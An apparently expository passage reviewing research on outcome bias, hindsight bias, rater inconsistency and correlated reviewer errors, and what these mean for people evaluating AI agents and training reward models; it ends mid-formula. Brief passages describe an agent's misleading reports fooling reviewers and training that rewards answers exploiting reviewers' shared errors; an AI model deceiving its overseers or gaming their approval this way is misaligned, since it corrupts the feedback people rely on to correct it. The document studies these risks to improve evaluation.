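In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in another.

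The students rated the physician 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the successful version scored 0.70 points higher. The description already gave the odds, so the death was no evidence of whether the choice was sensible. Baron and Hershey call this difference outcome bias. They asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

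Even a result that never happened can have this effect. In another of their experiments, a man turns down an 80% chance of $300 and takes a guaranteed $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his thinking at 15.1 when told the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 when told he would have won.

A third experiment tested cases where the outcome didn't match the quality of the reasoning. Students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them and that a red card would win them $20 each. The classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then from an ordinary deck. Switching decks makes sense after a black card, which is evidence against the unknown deck, but not after a red one. Yet when both draws lost, 12 of 29 students became less willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and only three became more willing. When both draws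 won, 13 became more willing and one became less willing.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, as a real reviewer would. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. The effect size, *d*, was 1.10, meaning the gap was 1.10 times the typical spread of individual ratings. When the patient made the decision himself, *d* was 0.77. The original effects were smaller (0.53 and 0.21), perhaps because many of the 1988 students remembered their first answer and repeated it.

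Most people in the replication thought they should take the outcome into account, with an average answer above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 said they should not, and even their ratings of the decision differed by 0.75 points between success and failure. A developer therefore can't assume that reviewers will try to ignore the outcome without being told to. Neither study had a group that rated the decision without being given an outcome, so it is unclear how much a failure lowers ratings and how much a success raises them.

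Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are useful evidence when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a reason to deceive. Much of the review of AI systems happens under these conditions. The payroll manager can't tell on Monday whether the agent opened the contracts, so the wrong payments should lower her opinion of its work. But an accountant who has the agent's complete log already knows what it did, so the result adds less information and still biases her judgment.

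### Thinking that the result was obvious

A related error concerns how predictable a result seems. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) describes experiments in which students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible endings as true, and each group was given a different ending. All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four endings.

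Students who didn't know how a conflict had ended gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events and groups of students. In all 24, students who had read an outcome rated it more likely than students who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, an effect known as hindsight bias.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had become cautious only after some defeats. In one set of students, those who had read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the Gurkas won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, someone who reads an agent's log after a failure may treat a warning message as decisive even though it would have looked routine beforehand.

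In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probabilities of possible events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. Similarly, a manager who says a month later that she had doubts about the payroll edit may be sincere but wrong.

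Later research has generally found a smaller bias than the outcome bias in the heart case. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39.

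Direct replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success is by Chen and colleagues, who tested 890 people and found a *d* of 0.60. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 people in Brazil and found a *d* of only 0.12 across all their comparisons combined. The other failure has a similar title and reports its main result in almost the same words, so the two may describe the same data.

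Delay appears to make hindsight bias worse. Roese and Vohs (2012), in their review *Hindsight Bias*, cite three studies in which the bias grew with the time between the event and the judgment, as people forgot details and relied on a simplified story. They conjecture that the best time to judge may be a few hours after an event, when emotions have settled but memory is still fresh.

Roese and Vohs also describe an experiment in which showing a traffic accident as a computer animation more than doubled hindsight bias compared with text and a diagram. In another, people who had watched events unfold remembered becoming confident of the ending earlier than they had. A reviewer who replays an agent's session could conclude that the agent should have noticed a problem before there was much sign of it.

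### Which remedies work

Telling people to ignore the outcome has little effect. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the bias was still 9.2 points. *Hindsight bias*, an online essay, describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city was negligent for not guarding against a flood. Of those who knew the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. Explicitly telling people to avoid hindsight bias reduced this only to 56%.

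Roese and Vohs recommend asking reviewers to explain how things could have turned out differently. In a study by Arkes and colleagues, physicians who gave a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who didn't, although some bias remained. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of more may decide that the actual result was inevitable.

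They call this method consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies with a remedy had effects as large as those without one. Both findings can be true, since the meta-analysis pooled different remedies and compared studies that also differed in other ways. A company should test the method on its own reviewers before relying on it.

Expertise is not a dependable protection either. Guilbault and colleagues found no overall relation between expertise and hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs expect expertise to help mainly in fields such as weather forecasting, where experts soon find out whether they were right. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to the decision maker's intentions before the rating reduced outcome bias.

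### When a treatment with a 90% chance of success fails

Suppose an AI recommends treatment A, which works for 90% of patients, over treatment B, which works for 70% and is otherwise the same. The patient receives A, and it fails. The recommendation was still right, but a reviewer who sees only the failure, and scores every success +1 and every failure −1, would give it −1. Training on that score alone would push the AI towards the worse treatment.

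The same crude scoring works well over many patients. On average, A scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and B scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The table shows how often each treatment would have the higher average if equal numbers of similar patients received them.

| Patients per treatment | A scores higher | Tie | B scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 66% | 7% |
| 10 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

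Averaging helps only if reviewers also see the successes. Baron and Hershey remark that we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. If a company reviewed only complaints, both treatments would score −1 in every case, and more reviews would never show which was better.

Rare, severe outcomes are harder to detect. Suppose that for a mild illness, drug C cures 99.9% of patients and kills the other 0.1%, while drug D cures 99% and leaves the rest no worse off. D is the better choice. But if reviewers look at 200 patients who took C, there is an 82% chance that none of them died. Reviewers would need to look at about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one death.

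More data wouldn't solve the problem if the scale stopped at −1. C would average 0.998 and D 0.98, so additional reviews would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Scoring a death at −5,000 would correct the ranking in the long run, since C's true average would be about −4. But a sample of 200 would average +1 with no deaths and about −24 with one, and neither is close to −4. A reviewer who judges the decision by its known risks doesn't have to wait for a death, because every case carries the 0.1% risk.

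### Judging the decision before seeing the result

Reviewers should therefore judge separately whether the AI chose sensibly with the information it had and how the choice turned out. They can use outcomes to correct the odds for later decisions. If A fails for 30 of 100 patients, its success rate is almost certainly below 90%, and the AI should account for that from then on.

Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this kind of learning with an urn that contains an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate for the next draw should rise, to about 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start, but that doesn't make the earlier estimate of 50% wrong.

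Reviewers can keep the two judgments apart by recording the first before they see the result. An accountant could receive the payroll file, the contracts and the agent's log, but not the record of Friday's payments. She would rate the edit and estimate the chance that everyone would be paid correctly. She would then see the payments and rate the edit again. The result can't have influenced her first rating, and nobody has to rely on her memory of it.

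None of the experiments above tested this procedure directly, so the case for it is an inference from their results. The procedure also doesn't remove bias from the second rating. The company could reduce that bias by asking her what changed her mind. If she now notices a night-shift rate in the contracts, she has found something the agent could have checked on Monday. If she can only say that the payments were wrong, her new rating may reflect the result more than the decision.

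This procedure suits outside reviewers better than users, who often learn the result by experiencing it. The later rating is still needed because the first is foresight feedback, which a false report can distort.

### What people remember of an experience

Users may also misremember what an interaction was like. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues tested how people remember discomfort. Thirty-two people held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, but 69% chose to repeat it.

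The researchers' explanation, known as the peak-end rule, is that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense and final moments and give little weight to how long it lasted. Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996). The colonoscopies in the study lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length had almost no relation to how painful patients later said they had been.

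If this applies to AI assistants, a user could forgive an hour of wasted effort because the session ended with a pleasant summary. Waiting a week to ask for her rating would not make her remember the lost hour. But a rating at the end of the session has the same weakness, since people in the cold-water study made their choice soon afterwards. Ratings during the session, or a record of how long the session took, would be better evidence of the time and effort she lost.

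### A second guess from the same person

Delay can also improve a judgment, even when the reviewer learns nothing new. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for a second guess, some immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, while one made three weeks later gave roughly a third.

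The likely reason is that people asked again at once still remember their first answer and the thinking behind it, so they repeat its errors. If both guesses have the same error variance σ², and their errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of the average is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging two judgments reduces the error variance by only 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, but by 25% if the correlation is 0.5. Errors are usually less correlated between two people than between one person's repeated judgments, so asking a second person helps more than asking the same person again. Averaging does not remove an error that someone makes every time.

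Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment and found that averaging a person's two guesses helped whether the second guess came immediately or three weeks later. According to their *Corrigendum* (2015), 471 people guessed again immediately and 140 after the delay. To have a 95% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones, they needed up to 452 people for the immediate guesses but no more than 61 for the delayed ones, because the original effect was much stronger after a wait. However, finding a benefit in both groups is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether waiting increases it.

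These were guesses about numbers, which have a correct answer. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* (2026) extends the idea to deciding whether two photographs show the same unfamiliar face. Combining several decisions by the same observer improved accuracy, even when the observer did the whole task three times in one session. Ratings of an AI's work differ from both tasks, but they also contain some random error that averaging could reduce.

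The best time for a reviewer to wait is therefore before the outcome is known. The payroll manager's Monday and Wednesday ratings could be worth averaging if she doesn't look up the first before giving the second. Once she knows about the wrong payments, her hindsight bias can grow the longer she waits.

### Blaming the wrong AI adviser

A reviewer who remembers events accurately may still not know which decision caused a result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this in a naval battle game. Players divided five aircraft between protecting their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then saw their final score. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played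 six games.

Both advisers gave imperfect advice, so players did best when they sometimes overruled them. The timing of the defence mattered most, and players scored highest when they sent aircraft late and a few at a time. The timing of the attack mattered much less. But after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and kept their approach to defence. After a good game, they were more likely to keep the same attack timing.

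Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong part of their strategy, and therefore the wrong adviser. They suggest that players associated losing with too little defence and held back their attacking aircraft as a precaution. Severe losses also made players more cautious overall, while mild ones had no clear effect.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about delay than its title suggests. Every player saw the final score at the end, so there was no comparison group with faster feedback. Players could also see a running score throughout, but they could not tell how much each decision had contributed to it. The researchers asked players how much they trusted each adviser but did not analyse the answers, so they inferred blame from changes in play. They judged those changes against the strategy that had scored best in their data, which may not be the best possible one.

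The same difficulty arises in training, where it is called credit assignment and researchers have developed algorithms for it. If one agent prepares the timesheets and another edits the payroll, an underpaid employee could easily blame the second agent for the first one's error, unless someone kept a dated record of what each agent received and changed.

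## Measurements of how consistent reviewers are

Even with a dated record of what each agent did, a company may not know why a reviewer changed her rating. Suppose the payroll manager approves the edit on Monday and rejects it a week later. She may have learned about the six wrong payments or reconsidered what she wanted from the agent. Or her answers may simply vary from day to day, in which case the company can't learn much from either rating.

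The randomised payroll experiment described earlier helps separate these explanations, because one group of managers rates again after seeing the payments and a second group rates again without new information. If 30% of the first group and 12% of the second change their verdict, seeing the payments accounts for about 18 of the 30 percentage points.

Plain subtraction gives a slightly low answer, because a manager whom the payments persuaded may also slip when she answers, and the slip hides her change of mind. If slips are random and equally likely in both groups, the share *q* whose underlying judgment changed is

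$$q = \frac{h - c}{1 - 2c}$$

where *h* is the rate of change with the new information and *c* the rate without it. Here *q* is 0.18/0.76, or about 24%. As *c* approaches 50%, the ratings become coin tosses and the formula stops working. For average scores, the company can simply subtract the second group's average change from the first group's.

The changes in the second group's answers still come from both unreliability and reflection. Asking some people the same question twice in one sitting would help separate the two, since they have little time to reconsider, though they may remember their first answer and repeat it. Researchers seldom collect even basic data on how often people change their answers. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review of research on language data, found that few papers reported how consistent each annotator's answers were over time.

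### Repeat ratings without new information

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The chatbot had access to facts about the person when it wrote one reply but not the other. Three days later, ten of the participants judged a total of 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of them (68%).

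People who had first called a reply "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons, a 15-point gap could easily be chance.

Under a simple model, 68% self-agreement means that one rating in five misreports the rater's own preference. The model assumes that each person has a settled favourite and picks it with probability *p* each time. Two choices by the same person then match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 68% when *p* is 80%.

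The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the "much better" comparisons, where it predicted 72.8% of choices. By the same arithmetic, *p* is about 85% for that group, so even a perfect model of these people's preferences would match only about that share of their recorded choices. Leaving out the weak preferences gives cleaner data but removes the close cases.

Two larger studies measured the same thing for moral choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing the order of the details. In the larger of their two experiments, 52 participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the pair, but only 86% to 88% of the time when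 opinion was divided.

Those figures aren't directly comparable with the 68%, because they measure how often each person gave their most frequent answer. Someone who gives her most frequent answer 86% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions about 76% of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to cause the inconsistency. For one contested pair of patients, people averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

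In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, most often for pairs with more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

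Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' details as the sessions went on. This could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer would want their later answers, or that they were tired, in which case a developer would want the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

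A much longer interval separates the ratings in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026). Someone chosen to speak for a disability organisation rated AI-generated pictures of its community from 1 to 5, then rated some of them again six months later. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

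Here *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement and *p_e* is the rate expected by chance. Chance agreement can be high. If two managers each approve 90% of payroll edits at random, they will agree on 82% of them. If two managers with that same approval rate agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5. Quadratic weighted kappa treats a two-point difference as four times as serious as a one-point difference.

The image rater's weighted kappa was 0.54, and most changes were by one point. The researchers looked at some of the changed ratings and concluded that the rater had become more critical, noticing errors such as a misused cane or missing signs that a dog was a guide dog. These errors were visible in the pictures the first time. The researchers also suggest that the second batch, being smaller, may have allowed more careful work. But the evidence comes from one person and a handful of examples, and nobody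 counted how many of the changes were corrections of this kind.

Consistency also depends on what the reviewer has to judge. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert, who had also designed the labels, did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began and 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. If the same holds for agent logs, a reviewer may be more consistent at finding the step where something changed than at judging whether the change was a mistake.

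Three families of language models labelled the same myths more consistently, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. Shvets proposes treating unusually stable labels as a sign that a human annotator has used AI. This is a hypothesis, since the comparison included only one human reader, but it is a useful warning against paying reviewers for consistency alone.

### Ratings that may express no preference

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that some ratings don't express a preference at all. They examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these, the prompt, reply and model were exactly the same. They sorted these 44 pairs into four groups.

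| Explanation | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misread or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that repeats the prompt word for word | 47 and 1 |
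| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers exclude ratings that reflect non-attitudes or give them less weight. They would treat constructed preferences with caution but still keep them, because someone who scores a neutral reply at 87 for its balance and later at 54 for its evasiveness has responded to a real feature of the reply each time.

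The 25 cases are 57% of the inconsistent repeats, so they provide little evidence of how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The researchers also classified the cases largely by their own view of the content, without asking the raters. They saw no plausible basis for a preference about a greeting, but a person who has just read several identical greetings might reasonably rate one lower.

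A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's scores for how harmful prompts are. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

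Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent ratings tend to be lenient, so averaging won't remove the bias. A simpler possibility is that the filter selects strict raters rather than careful ones. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because her scores have little room to differ. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

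Developers could use statistical models to estimate how reliable each rater is, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a single measure of noise would not distinguish a rating without information from one that depends on the wording. The inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which is evidence against carelessness as the cause. The researchers accept that someone who picks one reply 75% of the time has a weak preference, and that training on that preference can be reasonable.

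The kidney studies support that concession, since people were inconsistent mostly when the choice was close. Random choices between two greetings would do little harm in a large dataset, because the reward model would learn to score them about equally. The risk is greater when each item has only a few ratings, or when the same wording biases many raters in the same direction.

### How standards shift with practice

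Reviewers' judgments may also change because they have learned from the work. For *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle any number of reviewers and many kinds of rating. It compares the disagreement observed, *D_o*, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D_e*:

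$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.442. It was 0.514 for psychologists and communication experts and 0.394 for teachers, parents and adolescents. On average, annotators kept 65% of their original labels. Agreement between different annotators barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327. Annotators also worked faster in the last round and felt more certain of their answers.

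Annotators often changed the label "liking", a vague category, to "labeling", a more specific technique. The researchers then gave a language model 30 examples from either the first or the last round and compared its answers with the labels from the middle round. The overlap, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.521 with first-round examples to 0.536 with last-round examples.

The gain is small, and the same annotators had produced the test labels, so they may have settled into a shared way of labelling rather than become more accurate. They also attended a question-and-answer session after the first round, which gave them some new information before they repeated the task.

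This kind of practice could mislead a company that compares January's immediate ratings with June's delayed ones. If the accountant has reviewed 500 payroll edits in between, she may give lower scores in June because her standards have risen, whether or not she has seen the outcomes. The company could measure this effect by mixing a few of January's cases into her June work, without their outcomes, and then subtract the change in her scores for those cases from the overall difference.

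### Agreement between different reviewers

Reviewers usually agree with one another less than with their own earlier judgments, and how much they agree with one another depends on the task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. Alpha, a measure of agreement between labellers, averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven.

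The choice of measure can affect reported consistency as much as the task does. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call them equal. Two people gave the same answer in 44.0% of cases and avoided opposite answers in 90.0%. In most of their disagreements, one person saw a tie and the other had a preference. A company could truthfully say that these reviewers agreed less than half the time or that they rarely contradicted each other, so it needs to state which measure it used. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) is a guide to choosing a measure.

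High agreement doesn't mean that the reviewers are right. Three managers could all read the payroll agent's confident report and wrongly approve the edit, and their agreement would still be perfect.

### Why five reviewers can count as two

Averaging several judgments reduces error only to the extent that the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose that each of *K* reviewers makes errors with variance σ², and that any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains *K* terms for the individual reviewers and *K*(*K* − 1) terms for the pairs:

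$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}{K^2} = \frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}\,\sigma^2$$

For two judgments, this is the formula that applied earlier to one person's first and second guesses. If the errors were independent, *n* reviewers would have an error variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent reviewers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

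As the number of reviewers grows, the equivalent number of independent reviewers approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.3, five reviewers are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above about 3.3.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 2 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 20 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
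| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every accountant scores every edit half a point too high, ρ doesn't change, and averaging their scores doesn't remove the error.

A fluent but misleading answer produces correlated errors because everyone who reads it gets the same false impression. Suppose that 20% of the payroll agent's reports are misleading, and that each reader misjudges 80% of the edits with misleading reports and 5% of the rest. Each reader is then right 80% of the time. If five such readers made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 94% of the time. But because they tend to misjudge the same edits, the majority is right only 81% of the time. The correlation of their errors is 0.56, so any number of these readers would count as fewer than two independent reviewers.

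Training an AI on a panel's approval can make this worse. An answer that fools all five reviewers earns much more extra reward than an answer that fools one, so the training most strongly rewards answers that exploit errors the reviewers share.

Reviewing at different times or from different evidence might lower ρ. The Monday reader relies on the report, the accountant on the contracts, and the night-shift worker on her payslip, so a misleading report directly deceives only the Monday reader. In this example, two reviewers with independent errors would be worth more than a hundred readers of the same report. Spacing out the reviews might also help a little by itself, since averaging two guesses by the same person helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart.

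There seems to be no published measurement of ρ for people who reviewed the same AI action at different times or from different evidence, so this benefit is still a conjecture. Later reviewers can also share errors. For example, they may all judge a decision too harshly because they know the outcome was bad, or all rely on a table of rates that the agent has altered.

The closest measurements come from panels of language models. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 model judges that checked labels for online products. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though it still did better than any single judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.9 and 2.9 independent judges,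 respectively, so using different families helps only a little.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

### How many people 32 AI judges are worth

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared a larger panel of LLM judges with people. It used three sets of 1,000 language questions, and 100 people had already answered each question. In two of the sets, the question was whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The aim was to reproduce the spread of human answers, such as 60% for one option, 30% for another and 10% for the third.

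For each set, the researchers measured the models' error as the squared difference between the models' spread of answers and the human spread. They then calculated how many randomly chosen human answers per question would give the same error. In the first set, one human answer has an expected error of about 0.454, and *m* independent answers have an expected error of 0.454/*m*. The 32 models had an error of 0.197, so they did as well as 0.454/0.197, or about 2.3, human answers per question.

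In the other two sets, the panel was equivalent to 3.75 and 3.4 people. Li and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited models of the same kind would raise the three figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. When they instead counted answers as right or wrong, the panel had about two effective votes in each set.

The human answers are the standard here, so a mistake that most people make counts as part of the correct spread, and a panel that avoided it would score lower. These numbers therefore don't mean that two or three people are as accurate as 32 models.

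Li and colleagues also tried presenting the answer options in a different order. This changed some of the models' answers, but the new answers shared more error with the rest of the panel than independent changes would have. Replacing one or two of the most accurate models in a small panel with less accurate but less similar ones worked better, making the panel's majority vote slightly more accurate. This has not been tested with human reviewers, but the result suggests that a company should not automatically fill its panel with the five accountants who score best individually.

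### Choosing how to combine the judgments

Reviewers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, which may arise because a case is ambiguous, a reviewer is uncertain, opinions differ, or a question has several correct answers. If two accountants disagree about what the night-shift contracts require, they can settle it by checking the contracts. But if they disagree about whether the agent should have interrupted the manager with a question, one may care more about avoiding mistakes and the other about saving her time.

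Repeat ratings help distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues estimate the quality of annotators' work from their self-consistency, reasoning that a sincere person with an unusual opinion should express it consistently. But a reviewer can also repeat a factual mistake every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that she may also consistently take "helpful" to mean "comforting" while others take it to mean "informative". In that case, the company should reword the question.

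Asking for reasons catches some of these cases. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had annotators explain their labels, then judge in a second round whether each explanation was valid. The researchers treat a label as an error if the reasons for it are invalid, and as legitimate variation if they are valid, even when few people chose it.

Majority vote is suitable when a question has one right answer, the reviewers are right more often than not, and their errors are mostly independent. It works poorly when one reviewer knows something the others don't. For example, if four managers who have read the agent's report disagree with an employee whose payslip shows the wrong rate, the company should show the managers the payslip and ask again instead of letting the majority decide.

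Averaging works well for estimates of an amount, such as how many hours it will take to correct the payroll, if people are as likely to guess too high as too low. With only a few reviewers, the median is safer because one wild guess can't move it far. Averaging is misleading when opinion is split. If half the reviewers score an action 1 and half score it 5, the average is 3, even though no reviewer gave it that score.

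When people disagree about values, the developer should keep the full spread of answers and record who gave each one. A standard reward model loses this information. If 60% of choices favour reply A over reply B, the Bradley–Terry formula scores A about 0.4 points higher, whether 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, or each person chooses A 60% of the time. Asking the same people twice would distinguish these cases, because they would repeat their choice every time in the first and only 52% of the time in the second.

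Even when the developer knows how reviewers' preferences are split, it still has to decide what the AI should do. If the 60% and the 40% both hold firm preferences, the developer can let each user choose, have the AI ask first, or decide openly whose preference will be the default.

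## Comparisons of users, experts and affected people as reviewers

Knowing what each kind of reviewer can see and what she wants makes it easier to decide whose judgment should count. The user knows what she was trying to do, but the AI has had a chance to persuade her, and any harm the AI caused may fall on others. An expert can check the work but has to infer the user's aims from the record. A person affected by the action knows about harms the user didn't experience, but she may not know what the user asked for.

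In the payroll case, the manager knows she wanted the new rate in place by Friday with minimal disruption. The accountant can prove that six rows contradict the contracts, but can't tell whether the manager would have accepted a delay to correct them. The night-shift worker knows how being underpaid affected her that month, but she also has her own interests.

### The same conversation, rated by its user and by outsiders

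Outsiders often misjudge how satisfied a user was. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compares users' ratings of their own search conversations with outside annotators' ratings of the same conversations. In about a third of conversations, the user's rating matched that of only a minority of annotators, even after the researchers had reduced the number of rating levels.

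Predicting which reply someone would prefer is also difficult. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people held 200 conversations with chatbots and chose between different versions of each reply. Three outsiders then read seven of the conversations and predicted those choices. They were right 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

The outsiders did even worse at identifying what the person had wanted from the conversation, such as advice or a chance to vent. Their answers' overlap with the person's own ranged from 0.07 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lubrano and colleagues acknowledge that the outsiders may have ticked too few boxes. One language model scored 0.71 on the full set of conversations, so the transcripts probably contained more clues than the three outsiders used.

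One of the three outsiders had also taken part in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, he correctly predicted 60% of his own choices, compared with 64% of other people's. This is a single case, but it suggests that part of the gap between users and outsiders comes from users' inconsistency.

Adding outsiders makes their average more stable. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations about films. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between conversations. If one rater has reliability *R*₁, the average of *K* raters has

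$$R_K = \frac{K R_1}{1 + (K-1)R_1}$$

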